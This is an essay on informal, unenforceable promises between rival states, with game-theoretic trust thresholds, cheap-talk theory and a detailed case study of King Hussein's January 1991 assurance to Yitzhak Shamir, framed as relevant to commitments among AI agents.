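# Informal promises between rival states and what they suggest for commitment among AI agents

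## What an informal commitment is and why rivals find it hard to trust one

A pinky promise, or pinky swear, is a gesture in which two people, usually children, hook their little fingers together to mark a promise from one to the other. In Japan, where the custom dates from between 1600 and 1803, it is called *yubikiri*, "finger cut-off", and people often add a vow that whoever lies will have to swallow a thousand needles. Americans had a version by 1860, when Bartlett's *Dictionary of Americanisms* printed a rhyme to go with it: "Whoever tells a lie / Will sink down to the bad place", never to rise again.

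The custom has a gesture that both people will remember and a penalty they name aloud, but no enforcer. The children know that nobody will fetch the needles. If they keep the promise anyway, it must be for some reason other than the penalty, perhaps their friendship, or perhaps just that neither much wanted to cheat.

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, Donald Trump told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that he would play golf with Lee and his wife, and Lee's wife sealed it with a pinky promise. CNA's *South Korean leader books golf with Trump after 'pinky promise'* and The Korea Herald's *Lee posts Trump selfie, reveals golf invitation* both quote Lee's post, in which he admits that he first took the offer as a passing remark. When they met again in New York on 22 September, Trump shook Lee's hand, asked after his wife and said they should play golf some time, according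 to the Korean-language report by 최 (2026), *대미투자 진전 속 깜짝 성사*. The pledge as Lee quoted it had no date, so it would be hard to say that Trump had broken it.

Governments, including ones that have fought each other, sometimes rely on promises that no court can enforce, even in matters of war. In January 1991, for example, King Hussein of Jordan gave his word to Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir. AI agents, programs that act and negotiate on someone's behalf, now also make promises to one another that no court can enforce. In each case, the receiver has to decide whether to act on the promise before learning whether the other side meant it.

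### Treaties, tacit understandings and threats

An informal commitment is a spoken, written or implied promise made without the form and ratification of a treaty. Ratification is a state's final approval at home, often by its legislature, after its diplomats have signed. The political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, treats informality as a matter of degree. It depends partly on the rank of the person making the promise, since a head of state's word commits a government more visibly than a junior official's. It also depends on form, which ranges from a long written document, through an exchange of notes or a joint communiqué, to a purely oral bargain.

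Treaties, like informal promises, have no outside enforcer. Lipson calls the phrase "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" when people apply it to states. Courts and police enforce a domestic contract, but a state that wants its treaty partner to comply must see to that itself. Saddam Hussein, for example, declared null and void a border agreement with Iran whose text called the frontiers "inviolable, permanent and final". On Lipson's account, a government risks more of its reputation by breaking a treaty than by breaking an informal promise, because it makes the treaty pledge solemnly, in public and with its fullest authority.

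It is harder to tell whether a tacit understanding is a commitment, because neither side has stated it. In the last years of the Bretton Woods system, which fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, European central banks refrained from converting their large dollar holdings into gold. Lipson says Germany and France gave up that restraint because they believed the United States had dropped its own unspoken commitment to hold down inflation. This looks like a bargain, since each side's restraint depended on the other's. American policy towards Eastern Europe in the early Cold War is less clear. Washington did not try to dislodge the Soviet army, and some writers attribute this to an unspoken deal over spheres of influence. Lipson thinks it was prudence, because the attempt would have been dangerous and would probably have failed whatever Moscow did in return. Game theorists call this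 a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does what suits it best given what the other is doing. Such an equilibrium can be stable without any promise.

Lipson distinguishes an implied promise from a mere regularity by how the other side reacts when the pattern breaks. If it talks of betrayal and regrets its own earlier concessions, rather than just being surprised, there was an implied promise. Only an implied promise counts as an informal commitment. The test works only after the damage is done, and a government can always feign a sense of betrayal.

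Like a promise, a threat is a statement about one's future conduct, but it announces harm unless the other side gives way, while a promise offers something the other side wants. If a threat works, the other side complies and there is nothing to carry out, whereas a promiser must still keep its word after getting what it wanted. Between enemies, the promise that matters most is usually an assurance, a promise not to do harm, given to calm the other side's fear. Threats depend on assurances more than they appear to, because "withdraw or we attack" will not persuade a state that expects to be attacked even if it withdraws.

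### Why governments leave things informal

Governments often choose informal agreements, which is odd if formality makes a promise more credible. Lipson describes these agreements as the most common and least studied form of international cooperation, and he gives four reasons for choosing them.

Informal commitments can be made more quickly than treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, took seven and then failed to win ratification in the Senate. During the Cuban missile crisis, there was no time for such a process. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy on 26 October 1962, and Kennedy accepted the basic terms the next day. Their messages were themselves the agreement that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba and the United States would not invade.

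Informal commitments are also discreet. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to convey orally the points that were too sensitive to write down. One was the fate of the outdated American missiles in Turkey and Italy, because an open trade would have hurt America's standing as a great power and within NATO. The settlement thus had two degrees of informality, with the terms that were informal only for lack of time put in writing and the embarrassing ones kept more hidden.

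Informal agreements avoid ratification, which can be difficult. One of the treaties handing over the Panama Canal passed the US Senate with only one vote to spare, after heavy lobbying and significant amendments. Informal agreements are also easy to revise. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, sets its production quotas informally, even though its members' incomes depend on them, so that it can change them when the market moves.

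Informal promises are flexible, but that also makes them easy to abandon. A ratification debate is slow and public, but it shows the other side how much support an agreement has and gathers officials and interest groups who will later defend it. A leader's private promise gives the other side no such information. If the promise is only spoken, the сhief additional problem is that the parties can remember it differently; as Lipson puts it, nobody "ever lost an argument in the retelling". The listener also may not know whether the speaker had the authority to make the promise, and officials can make mistakes when they turn it into written orders.

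Two of his cases show what can happen when a commitment lacks visibility or clarity. After the Second World War, the West European governments reluctantly agreed to join the American embargo on exports to the Soviet bloc, on condition that their help stay secret, because the embargo was unpopular at home. The United States Congress did not believe the State Department's quiet reassurances and passed a law to cut off aid to allies that failed to help. In the other case, American and Israeli intelligence share information but also spy on each other a little. Each side tolerates some of this as "normal cheating". The two governments have signed informal accords since 1951, partly to settle how much is acceptable, but the accords still leave room for dispute.

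International law offers few ways to enforce a promise, so the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states often weaken their promises further by choosing soft law (rules without full legal force) or by leaving out monitoring and procedures for settling disputes. Lipson's four reasons partly explain this, since a government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out has reason to want a way out. Informal promises also have the small advantage of being less likely to deceive the naive, because everybody expects less of them. Treaties raise expectations, which an unscrupulous state can exploit.

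According to Lipson, international lawyers treat virtually all international commitments as binding, whether oral or written, and whether a head of state or a lower official made them, unless the parties clearly say otherwise. He gives the example of SALT II. In 1981 the State Department said that the United States "would not undercut" the unratified treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. For a lawyer, that statement committed the country, but the Reagan administration argued for another year over whether to honour it. Domestic courts push people to put agreements in writing by refusing to uphold many oral ones, but states face no such pressure. A spoken promise between governments may therefore be legally binding even though the government that receives it has no one to enforce it.

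### The commitment problem

Without promises they can believe, rival states may fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. War is costly and risky, so rational states should be able to find such a settlement, as Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. One of the main explanations for why they sometimes fail is the commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the bargain and the other knows this. Powell (2006) traces this problem to the anarchy of international politics, meaning that there is no authority above states. States may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement, and may also have reason to renege on it.

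Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* gives a clear example from civil wars. A government weakened by an insurgency offers the rebels a share of power. The rebels would accept if they could count on keeping it, but once they stop fighting, the government recovers its strength and can take the concessions back. The government may be entirely sincere when it makes the offer, but the rebels worry about what it will do once it is stronger. They therefore keep fighting, even though the result may be worse for everyone than the deal they were offered.

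Suppose two parties have each promised restraint, and each must now choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (keep the promise) or defect (break it). Four payoffs describe the possible outcomes. Each party gets R ("reward") if both cooperate and P ("punishment") if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets S ("sucker's payoff") and the defector gets T ("temptation").

| | R: both cooperate | P: both defect | S: cheated | T: cheats a cooperator |
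|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy type | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Exploiter | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last column differs. An exploiter gets 6 from cheating a cooperator and 4 from cooperating with it. If the other side defects, the exploiter gets 2 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. So it defects whatever it expects the other side to do, and two exploiters end with 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises beforehand does not change these payoffs.

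A trustworthy type prefers mutual cooperation, worth 4, to cheating, worth 3. An example is a state that mainly wants to be safe, for which even a successful surprise attack brings casualties and a neighbour bent on revenge. Two such states have no quarrel that requires fighting, and if each is sure the other will cooperate, both do. But a trustworthy state that expects the other to defect will defect too, because mutual defection is worth 2 to it and cooperating alone is worth 0. If both expect defection, both defect. The result is the same as between the exploiters, though the motive is fear rather than greed, and each side's defection appears to confirm the other's fear.

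These types follow the definition of trust in Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Trust is the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's cooperation, and mistrust is the belief that it would rather exploit. Wheeler (2008), following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that this definition is too thin, because a thoroughgoing egoist never passes up a profitable chance to exploit someone, whereas trust requires people who will sometimes forgo their own advantage. The arithmetic can accommodate this objection by giving a leader who finds betrayal repugnant a lower T. But the receiver of a promise should still care why T is low, because a T that is low only because cheating happens not to pay this year may rise next year, while a scruple may last longer.

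### How much trust cooperation takes

In practice neither side can see the other's type. Let p be the probability, in the eyes of a trustworthy party, that its counterpart is trustworthy too, and suppose for the moment that a trustworthy counterpart will cooperate and an exploiter will cheat. The party's expected payoffs are then:

- from cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
- from defecting: pT + (1 − p)P

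Cooperating is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the other side is trustworthy at which cooperating is the better choice:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the numbers above, P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

A party that has no wish to cheat should keep its promise only if it thinks the odds are at least two to one that the other side is honest as well, because it loses twice as much by trusting an exploiter as by suspecting an honest partner. If it trusts an exploiter, it gets 0 instead of 2. If it suspects an honest partner, it gets 3 instead of 4. A party that is 60 per cent sure of its counterpart therefore defects, even though it thinks the other side is probably honest, because cooperating is worth 2.4 to it and defecting 2.6. At 80 per cent the values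 are 3.2 and 2.8, so it cooperates.

The threshold also rises with the stakes. If being cheated means having an air force destroyed on the ground, S is far below P, so P − S is much larger than R − T and the required probability approaches certainty. Rivals therefore need the most trust where a mistake would be worst. An exploiter has no threshold, because with T at 6, defecting yields exactly 2 more than cooperating at every value of p.

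Being two-thirds sure that the other side is trustworthy is enough only if a trustworthy counterpart is certain to cooperate. In practice, a trustworthy counterpart has doubts of its own. Suppose a party is 80 per cent sure that the other side is trustworthy, and 80 per cent sure that, if so, the other side trusts it enough to cooperate. The chance that the other side cooperates is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, which is just below the two-thirds threshold, so the party defects. Two sides can therefore each believe that the other is probably trustworthy and still fail to cooperate, because neither is sure enough that the other trusts it.

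A bare promise should do little to raise these probabilities for a careful listener, because it is cheap talk, a message that anyone can send without penalty and that binds nobody. An exploiter will send it too, and has more to gain from being believed, since the other side's cooperation lifts its payoff from 2 to 6, while an honest partner's rises only from 2 to 4. Even an honest party that has already decided to defect out of fear would like the other side to cooperate, because it would then get 3 instead of 2.

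A costly signal could persuade the listener. This is an act that a party planning to cheat would lose too much by imitating. Parties can also change the payoffs with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking a promise impossible or unprofitable. One such device is collateral, something of value that a party hands over beforehand and loses if it breaks the promise. Historically, it was often a human hostage. A monitor, a third party that observes and reports whether a promise is kept, makes cheating harder to hide. Lipson notes that a state with a poor reputation will convince nobody without such supports.

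Informality tends to remove the signals that help states trust each other. Verdier argues in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that partners in a formal agreement can show whether they intend to cooperate by accepting burdens up front or by making a commitment that will be harmful to break later. Informal partners can do neither, because the attraction of informality is that it spares them those burdens. A cooperative state whose partner is an exploiter may then be exploited indefinitely. A leader who makes an informal promise avoids months of negotiation and a bruising vote, but a government planning to cheat might not have been willing to go through them.

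## The word King Hussein gave Yitzhak Shamir in January 1991

Jordan lies between Israel and Iraq. In 1990 it was still formally at war with Israel, and its ruler, King Hussein, was on close terms with Saddam Hussein of Iraq. Shamir's party, the Likud, held that "Jordan is Palestine" and that Israel would lose nothing if the Palestinians overthrew the king and made the country their state. The historian Avi Shlaim argues in *Israel and the Conflict* (1994) that this position pushed the king towards Iraq, because an alliance with Saddam was his only means of deterring the Likud from acting on it.

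Israel worried most about the alliance's cooperation in the air. *Ex-Mossad chief* (Schiff, 2006) summarises an account of it from the memoir of Efraim Halevy, an officer of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Jordanian and Iraqi planes trained together, and when Israel raised this with Hussein, he said it saved his air force money. After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, Israeli intelligence found that Iraqi pilots were flying reconnaissance along the edge of the Negev desert in aircraft with Jordanian markings. Israel was already nervous about Iraqi flights there because its nuclear reactor at Dimona was nearby. It warned Hussein that it would be forced to take military action against Jordan.

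Five days after the invasion of Kuwait, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Arens, said that Israel would act if the Iraqi army entered Jordan. Hussein answered that his country would not allow "tourist visits" by foreign armies, according to the Jewish newspaper J. Weekly.

Hussein tried to talk Saddam into leaving Kuwait and failed. He was then isolated. The Americans told him that he was either with them or against them, and 400,000 refugees were arriving from the Gulf. Jordan mobilised almost a quarter of a million people and deployed its forces facing Iraq and Israel, as well as to the north and south. Hussein later told Shlaim, in an interview that The New York Review of Books published in 1999, that Jordan could not expect to win, but that anyone who attacked it would suffer a lot of damage, and that neither Iraq nor Israel could use its land or airspace.

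Israel could not easily tell why Jordanian troops were in the Jordan Valley, because they would have been in the same place whether they meant to stop an Israeli attack, launch their own, or clear the way for an Iraqi one.

### The meeting near London

Shamir and Hussein met in secret on the weekend of 4–5 January 1991, less than two weeks before the American-led coalition attacked Iraq. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Shamir-Hussein Meeting on Jordan’s Neutrality during the 1991 Gulf War* places the meeting at the king's house in Ascot, near London. Shamir brought four men: Halevy, the cabinet secretary Elyakim Rubinstein, the director-general of his office Yossi Ben-Aharon, and Ehud Barak, then deputy chief of the general staff. Hussein brought his chief of staff, General Zeid Bin-Shakar.

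The accounts disagree even about when the talks took place. In Halevy's version, they took place on Friday evening and lasted five hours. Shamir wanted a meticulous record, but Rubinstein and Ben-Aharon observed the Sabbath and refused to write or to have anyone take notes in front of them. Shamir ruled that the occasion overrode the Sabbath and told Halevy to take the notes. In J. Weekly's version, the Sabbath was quiet, the king listened to the songs at one of the kosher meals, and the talks began only on Saturday night and ended after midnight. If Halevy is right about the notes, the promise was less informal than it sounds. No account mentions a signed text, but the Israelis were guarding against the weakness Lipson sees in oral bargains, that each side remembers them differently.

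Hussein told Shlaim that Shamir began by describing a dilemma. Shamir said that Israel had not been vigilant enough in 1973, and an Arab attack had done great damage. Now Jordan had mobilised, and his generals wanted Israeli troops facing the Jordanian ones. They thought anything else would be irresponsible because the distance across the Jordan Valley was so short. Hussein replied that Shamir would be within his rights, but that two mobilised armies so close together might start a war by accident. When Shamir asked about Jordan's position, Hussein said that it was "purely defensive", and that he would try to stop anyone who trespassed on Jordan from any direction.

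Shamir asked, "Do I have your word?" Hussein said yes. Shamir said that this was good enough for him and that he would keep his people from moving. According to Hussein, Shamir did as he said.

In the terms of the previous section, Hussein gave an assurance and Shamir responded with restraint. But Hussein's sentence about trespassers also contained a threat to Israel, because "from any direction" included trespassers coming from Israel.

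### What each of them promised

Rumours of the meeting circulated for years. In one version, reported by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Jordan could support Iraq in public as long as it gave no practical help. The participants' accounts came later. The journalist Moshe Zak's *Thirty Years of Clandestine Meetings* (1995) relied on a conversation with Shamir in August 1994. Hussein spoke to Shlaim in December 1996. Halevy's memoir appeared in 2006. Barak described the meeting in an essay for a book about Shamir, which Israel Hayom's *The real Yitzhak Shamir* quoted just after Shamir died in 2012.

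The only early document on King Hussein's meeting with Shamir is an American cable, *Hussein/Armitage Meeting January 21, 1991* (Armitage, 1991). Richard Armitage, President Bush's envoy to Jordan, sent it to the White House on 21 January 1991 to report a private talk in which the king had told him of the meeting. The Wilson Center calls the cable the first archival evidence of the meeting, since all earlier accounts relied on memory.

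| Account | Jordan's side | Israel's side | Israeli flights over Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussein, in The New York Review of Books | A defensive posture and resistance to any trespasser | No movement of troops in reply | Not discussed separately |
| Shamir, as told to Zak | No Iraqi base for aggression against Israel | Respect for Jordan's territory and airspace | Israel promised none |
| J. Weekly | No entry for Iraqi planes or the Iraqi army | No use of Jordan's airspace, unless Iraq invaded Jordan | Israel promised none |
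| Halevy, as reported by Schiff | No Iraqi fighters in Jordan's airspace | No promise reported | Israel asked; the king refused |
| Barak, in Israel Hayom | No promise reported | No promise reported | The king vowed to send planes against any intruder |
| Hussein, as told to Armitage | Troops in the east to counter an Iraqi incursion | No promise reported | Jordan would resist |

Hussein's version in the interview is about Jordanian and Israeli soldiers facing each other across a valley, while the Israeli versions are about Iraq. Both subjects could easily have come up in one long evening, and Hussein's promise to stop trespassers covers the Iraqis too. Still, only Hussein reports that the generals were pressing to mobilise and that Shamir agreed to hold them back, the part of the story people tend to remember. Shlaim offers some indirect support for it, writing that at the turn of the year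 Israel saw worrying signs that Jordan was concentrating forces east of the river.

The disagreement over flights matters more. According to Shamir, as reported by Zak, he agreed to respect Jordan's airspace at the king's request. Halevy and Barak remember that Israel wanted to cross that airspace and the king refused. These accounts could both be true if Shamir asked, was refused and then promised to stay out. Even then, it would matter whether Israel kept its planes out because it had given its word or because it expected Jordan to shoot at them.

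There is some early evidence for the refusal. Shlaim, drawing on a special report in the Israeli daily *Ma'ariv* of 29 March 1991, describes a meeting on 4 January between Ben-Aharon and senior Jordanians close to the king. Ben-Aharon assured them that Israel had no plans to bring down the monarchy, and they told him that Israeli aircraft could not use Jordan's airspace under any circumstances. Ben-Aharon was with Shamir that weekend, so this was quite possibly the same meeting, reported without mention of the two leaders. If so, the refusal was in print within three months, before any of the participants had written memoirs.

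J. Weekly adds conditions that make the bargain looser than a simple exchange of promises. The bargain did not cover ballistic missiles, which Jordan had no means of stopping, and Shamir remained free to act if the Iraqis entered Jordan. Saddam was also supposed to take part, because Hussein wanted the Israeli promise partly to obtain a matching one from him. Shamir disregarded that prospect. In April 1990 Saddam had sent word through Egypt's president that he had no intention of attacking Israel and wanted a similar declaration in return. Shamir made the declaration and heard nothing more.

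The cable is weaker evidence than its date suggests. Armitage reported that Hussein had urged Shamir to "do nothing" about the recent Scud attacks, but Iraq fired its first Scud missiles at Israel almost two weeks after the meeting. Either Hussein had spoken of attacks he expected, or he or Armitage confused the meeting with later events. Armitage was also passing on what the king had told him, so the cable does not independently confirm the king's account. It does show that Hussein was describing his position as neutrality backed by force within about two weeks of the meeting, long before the peace treaty could have led anyone to sentimentalize it.

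All of these men had reasons to slant the story. In January 1991 Hussein needed to convince Washington that he was not Saddam's ally. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Former Jordan PM Mudar Badran Recalls King Hussein’s Predicament with Iraq-Kuwait Crisis*, his former prime minister recalls the American pressure and the economic crisis that resulted from standing by Iraq. By 1996 Hussein had made peace with Israel, and the story presented him as a man whose word an enemy would accept. In the interview he dismissed the talk of conspiring with Iraq as unfounded and did not mention the Iraqi pilots. He also called Barak the chief of staff, a small error that gives some reason not to treat the dialogue as a transcript.

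For Shamir, a promise to Hussein was a more dignified reason for holding back than American pressure. Mosaic's *Three Inside Perspectives on Jordan’s Late Peacemaker King* (2020) calls Halevy the two leaders' "trusted intermediary", so the more important the meeting was, the more important his own role was. Barak was writing in a tribute.

Historians have few ways to correct for this. The New York Review of Books quotes Shlaim's complaint that Jordan has "no proper national archive". *Getting History Wrong* (Lozowick, 2008) reports that when Shlaim's biography of Hussein came out, Shimon Shamir, Israel's first ambassador to Jordan, faulted him for relying too heavily on interviews.

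The accounts broadly agree on the core, though. Jordan would keep Iraq's forces out, would not attack Israel, and would not let Israel through either. The least certain part of the accounts is what Shamir gave in return.

### What stood behind the word

Hussein would have said that his position was purely defensive even if he had meant to let the Iraqi army through, so Shamir must have had other reasons to believe him. The most important was probably that it suited Hussein to keep his promise, since he could have lost his kingdom in a war between Iraq and Israel on Jordanian soil. His payoff from cheating (T in the previous section) was therefore low, whatever his scruples. J. Weekly reports that Shamir took the offer seriously because he knew that keeping Iraq out was a vital Jordanian interest.

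Shamir was less sure that Hussein would be able to keep his word. After the meeting he sent Bush a message saying that the presence of Iraqi forces in Jordan would cross a red line, and that although Israel did not intend to strike at the king, "he must be deterred" from helping Iraqi aggression. The message is in some tension with "good enough for me", but Shamir seems to have believed Hussein and taken precautions anyway.

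Shamir also demanded information from his hosts about Jordan's military cooperation with Iraq, and Barak asked about the joint manoeuvres and the reconnaissance flights. Bin-Shakar swore that the manoeuvres were over. Israel could check some of this itself, and had already caught Iraqi pilots in Jordanian colours. Jordan's soldiers, for their part, would presumably have noticed if Israeli units had filled the other side of the valley.

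Hussein and Israeli representatives also had a long history of private talks, which began in 1963. Zak counts more than seven hundred hours of conversation and thirty-nine agreements, all secret and most of them verbal. The publisher of Shlaim's biography puts the talks at over a thousand hours, in a description carried by the bookseller Powell's, so neither figure can be exact. Shlaim writes on the History News Network that most of the meetings took place at the London home of the king's Jewish doctor. Others were in Paris, on the royal yacht, in an air-conditioned caravan in the desert and, once, at the Mossad's headquarters.

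Much of the business between Israel and Jordan was routine. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported on a 1987 book by two Israeli journalists that described the two states cooperating on mosquitoes, water and pollution while formally at war. The two governments also returned hikers who strayed over the border. Matters like these give each side many low-risk chances to find out whether the other does what it says.

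A few of the dealings were larger. Zak reports that Israel handed over more than 75 square kilometres near the Dead Sea in 1970, and that in 1975 it straightened the border so that Jordan could build its road to Aqaba. Israeli intelligence helped to foil attempts on Hussein's life. In September 1970, Syrian tanks crossed into Jordan to support the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which was fighting the Jordanian army. Israel massed troops near Syria, which in Zak's view helped to turn the tanks back. Hussein, however, told Shlaim that Israel's main help was that it "did not take advantage of the moment", when Jordan was at its weakest.

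Hussein preferred to keep these understandings unwritten. In 1972 Moshe Dayan, then Israel's defence minister, proposed turning Israel's verbal promise to defend Jordan into a formal pact, under which Jordan would join no alliance against Israel. The king avoided answering. Zak attributes this to the verbal promises having held up over time. Possessing a signed pact with Israel would also have been dangerous for an Arab ruler.

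Hussein's grandfather, King Abdullah, also preferred unwritten promises. According to Shlaim (2017), in *Jordanian Perspectives on Israel*, Abdullah reached an understanding with the Zionist leadership through Golda Meir in 1947 to divide Palestine peacefully, with a Jewish state in one part and Abdullah taking the Arab part. The Zionists tried several times to get this in writing. Abdullah declined, on the grounds that a text was unnecessary if there was trust and would not help if there was none.

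Four days before the British mandate in Palestine expired in May 1948, Abdullah told Meir that he was no longer a free man. He was now one of five Arab rulers preparing to invade, and would be denounced as a traitor if he stood aside. He did not deny the understanding. His army entered Palestine but mostly stayed out of the area intended for the Jewish state, and most of its battles with Israel were in and around Jerusalem, which the understanding did not cover. Shlaim concludes that Abdullah neither completely betrayed the understanding nor fulfilled its spirit. Other historians, notably Avraham Sela, deny that there was any collusion. If Shlaim is right, Hussein's promise carried a similar risk, since a king may give his word sincerely and then find that other Arab governments, or his own subjects, will not let him keep it.

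In June 1967 Israel sent Hussein a message saying that he would come to no harm if he stayed out of the war. He told Shlaim that it arrived too late, because he had already placed his army under a joint Arab command, and that Jordan would have torn itself apart if he had refused to fight. He had felt betrayed when Israel raided the West Bank village of Samu in 1966. In 1987 he reached an agreement in London with Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, but it came to nothing because Shamir opposed it, whereas in 1991 Shamir made the Israeli promise himself and had the power to carry it out.

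Finally, the mobilisation of Jordan's army, which had alarmed Shamir's generals, was also a reason to think that Hussein could do what he promised. The army gave him some means of keeping the Iraqis out, and the troops in the east that he described to Armitage were in the right place for it. The army also made crossing Jordan dangerous for Israeli aircraft.

### Whether the promise stopped a war

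Coalition aircraft attacked Iraq on 17 January. The first eight Scuds hit Tel Aviv and Haifa the following night, and by the end of the war Iraq, firing over Jordan, had launched 39 at Israel. One killed three people and wounded 96 in Ramat Gan on 22 January. Iraqi troops did not enter Jordan. Israel did not strike Iraq and, as Hussein remembered it, did not mobilise against Jordan.

People who admire the story credit the promise with preventing a war between Israel and Jordan. Zak makes the bolder claim that the promise "goes far to explain" why Israel did not hit back at Iraq. He argues that Israeli planes would have had to cross Jordan to reach the launchers in western Iraq, and Shamir had promised that they would not.

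One difficulty for Zak's account is that Israeli planes could reach Iraq without crossing Jordan. Arens hinted at this publicly four days after the meeting, when he said that Israel could attack Iraq by air "not necessarily across Jordan". According to an American version that Shlaim cites, Arens asked Washington during the war for a corridor through Saudi Arabia so that Israeli planes could avoid Jordan. The Americans refused to allow that route, which Shamir's promise did not forbid.

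In September 1990 the United States asked Israel neither to strike first nor to respond if Iraq attacked, because the Arab members might leave the coalition if Israel fought. Shamir agreed not to strike first. On 11 January, a week after he had met Hussein, an American delegation asked him to hold back even if Iraq attacked. He refused to promise this, though he said Israel would try to stay out. He clearly did not think his bargain with Hussein had already settled whether Israel would respond to an attack.

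The delegation also offered two Patriot anti-missile batteries, with American crews, in return for a promise not to respond to a missile attack. Israel declined. It accepted the batteries after the first Scuds landed because the public badly wanted them, though its own experts did not rate them highly. The Patriots had only partial success against the missiles, and probably did more to relieve the political pressure on the government than to protect the cities.

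Washington had a more direct means of control, the electronic codes that let aircraft identify one another as friendly. It withheld them from Israel, so coalition pilots might have shot down Israeli planes over Iraq by mistake, according to sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times report *Israel Lacked U.S. Codes to Protect Its Jets* in the first days of the war. An American military official denied that this was a form of pressure. The same report describes an unwritten "understanding", reached on the day of the first attack, that the Americans would clear a path if a Scud did severe damage and Israel decided to retaliate. Nobody had settled how severe the damage had to be, or who would judge it. More than twenty years later, Arens still said the missing codes had made any Israeli air operation "effectively impossible".

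Israel's generals opposed striking at first. On 23 January the chief of staff, Dan Shomron, and Barak told ministers that Saddam was firing the missiles to draw Israel in and split the coalition, and that retaliating would be a mistake. Shlaim considers this advice decisive. In his essay, Barak recalls that the chief of staff was among those who lobbied for action, but this fits only the later weeks, when Shomron had changed his mind. J. Weekly lists the promise to Hussein among Shamir's considerations, but after two others: the damage was too slight to justify revealing Israel's military resources, and Jordan was a useful buffer that kept Iraqi artillery away from the river.

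Arens's account of the last weeks is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Zak's account. Arens told Israel Hayom that Shamir opposed any attack in the first half of the war but was ready to consider one in the second. In February, Arens took Bush a plan to land troops in western Iraq and search for the launchers on the ground. On 27 February, Shamir allowed a test flight over Jordan to find out how determined the Jordanians were to stop Israeli planes bound for Iraq, but it was cancelled because of bad weather. The ceasefire followed the next day, and the cabinet never discussed the plan.

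If Shamir had promised to respect Jordan's airspace, he was prepared to break that promise, but the weather prevented him. If he had made no promise and had only heard Hussein refuse, he was planning to test whether the refusal was serious. Either way, the planners wanted to measure Jordan's willingness to fight.

Arens is a partisan witness, since he had wanted to retaliate for weeks, and Halevy, Rubinstein and Shamir himself all said that Shamir held firm throughout. But Shlaim, using a 1991 interview with Arens and an article that Shomron published the same year, confirms that the army was ready to carry out the plan and that Shomron by then favoured it. Arens is the only source for Shamir's consent to the flight. American opposition and the generals' early advice are enough to explain why Israel did not strike Iraq, though the promise may have contributed a little.

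There is a better case that Hussein's word prevented an accidental war. Neither side wanted to fight, but each might have misread the other, and a believable assurance can solve that kind of problem. If Hussein remembered correctly, his word kept Israel from moving its army into the valley, where two forces on alert would have faced each other at close range while missiles passed overhead.

Israel and Jordan might have avoided war even without the promise. Israel had been sending reassuring messages to Amman through third parties since the autumn, and most of its government had come to see the king as worth keeping in power. The main exception was Ariel Sharon, the housing minister, who wanted to hit Iraq partly because doing so might destabilise Jordan. Armies can also face each other for months without firing. The promise probably made an accidental war less likely, but nobody can say how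 likely one had been.

Hussein and Shamir met again in London on 7 July 1991, and the king thanked Shamir for sparing Jordan. Schiff attributes Shamir's decision to give up the idea that Jordan was Palestine to the growing rapport between the two men. In October 1994, Israel, then led by Yitzhak Rabin, signed a peace treaty with Jordan. Each state agreed not to let a third party's forces enter or operate on its territory in a way that could harm the other's security. Zak reads that clause as an allusion to the Iraqi flights. On that reading, the treaty made Hussein's spoken promise to Shamir a written obligation.

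## Whether a spoken promise, a handshake or an oath binds by itself

Shamir already had other reasons to expect Jordan to stay out of the war when he asked King Hussein for his word, and Hussein's word may have added nothing to them. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a listener learns nothing from a promise to cooperate, even when both sides would be glad to cooperate.

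His reason is also why a bare promise is cheap talk. An exploiter wants the other side to cooperate, and so does a trustworthy party that has decided to defect out of fear, because defecting against a cooperator earns the temptation payoff T rather than the mutual-defection payoff P. Both therefore make the same promise as a party that means to keep it, and the listener cannot tell which kind of party is speaking.

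Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties a believable message might have. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what it says. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to, hoping he will join her, sends a message with both properties. The trustworthy party's promise is self-committing, because if the other side believes it and cooperates, keeping it yields 4 and breaking it yields 3. But it is not self-signalling, since even a party that intends to break it would rather be believed. An exploiter's promise has neither property.

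Aumann's argument therefore depends on T being higher than P. Suppose that cheating a cooperator gave the trustworthy party a payoff of only 1, perhaps because its allies would desert it if it attacked a neighbour that had stood its army down. If it meant to defect, it would then prefer the other side to defect too, and would have no reason to promise cooperation falsely, so its promise would be informative.

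Joseph Farrell answered Aumann's argument in 1988, before Aumann published it, arguing that it matters whether a party chooses its move or its message first. Aumann's speaker has already decided to defect and chooses its message to serve that decision. But a party may also speak first, then decide what to do given what it has said. If a trustworthy party thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other side believed it and will cooperate, its best move is to keep the promise. The listener can work this out, and so has some reason to believe the promise.

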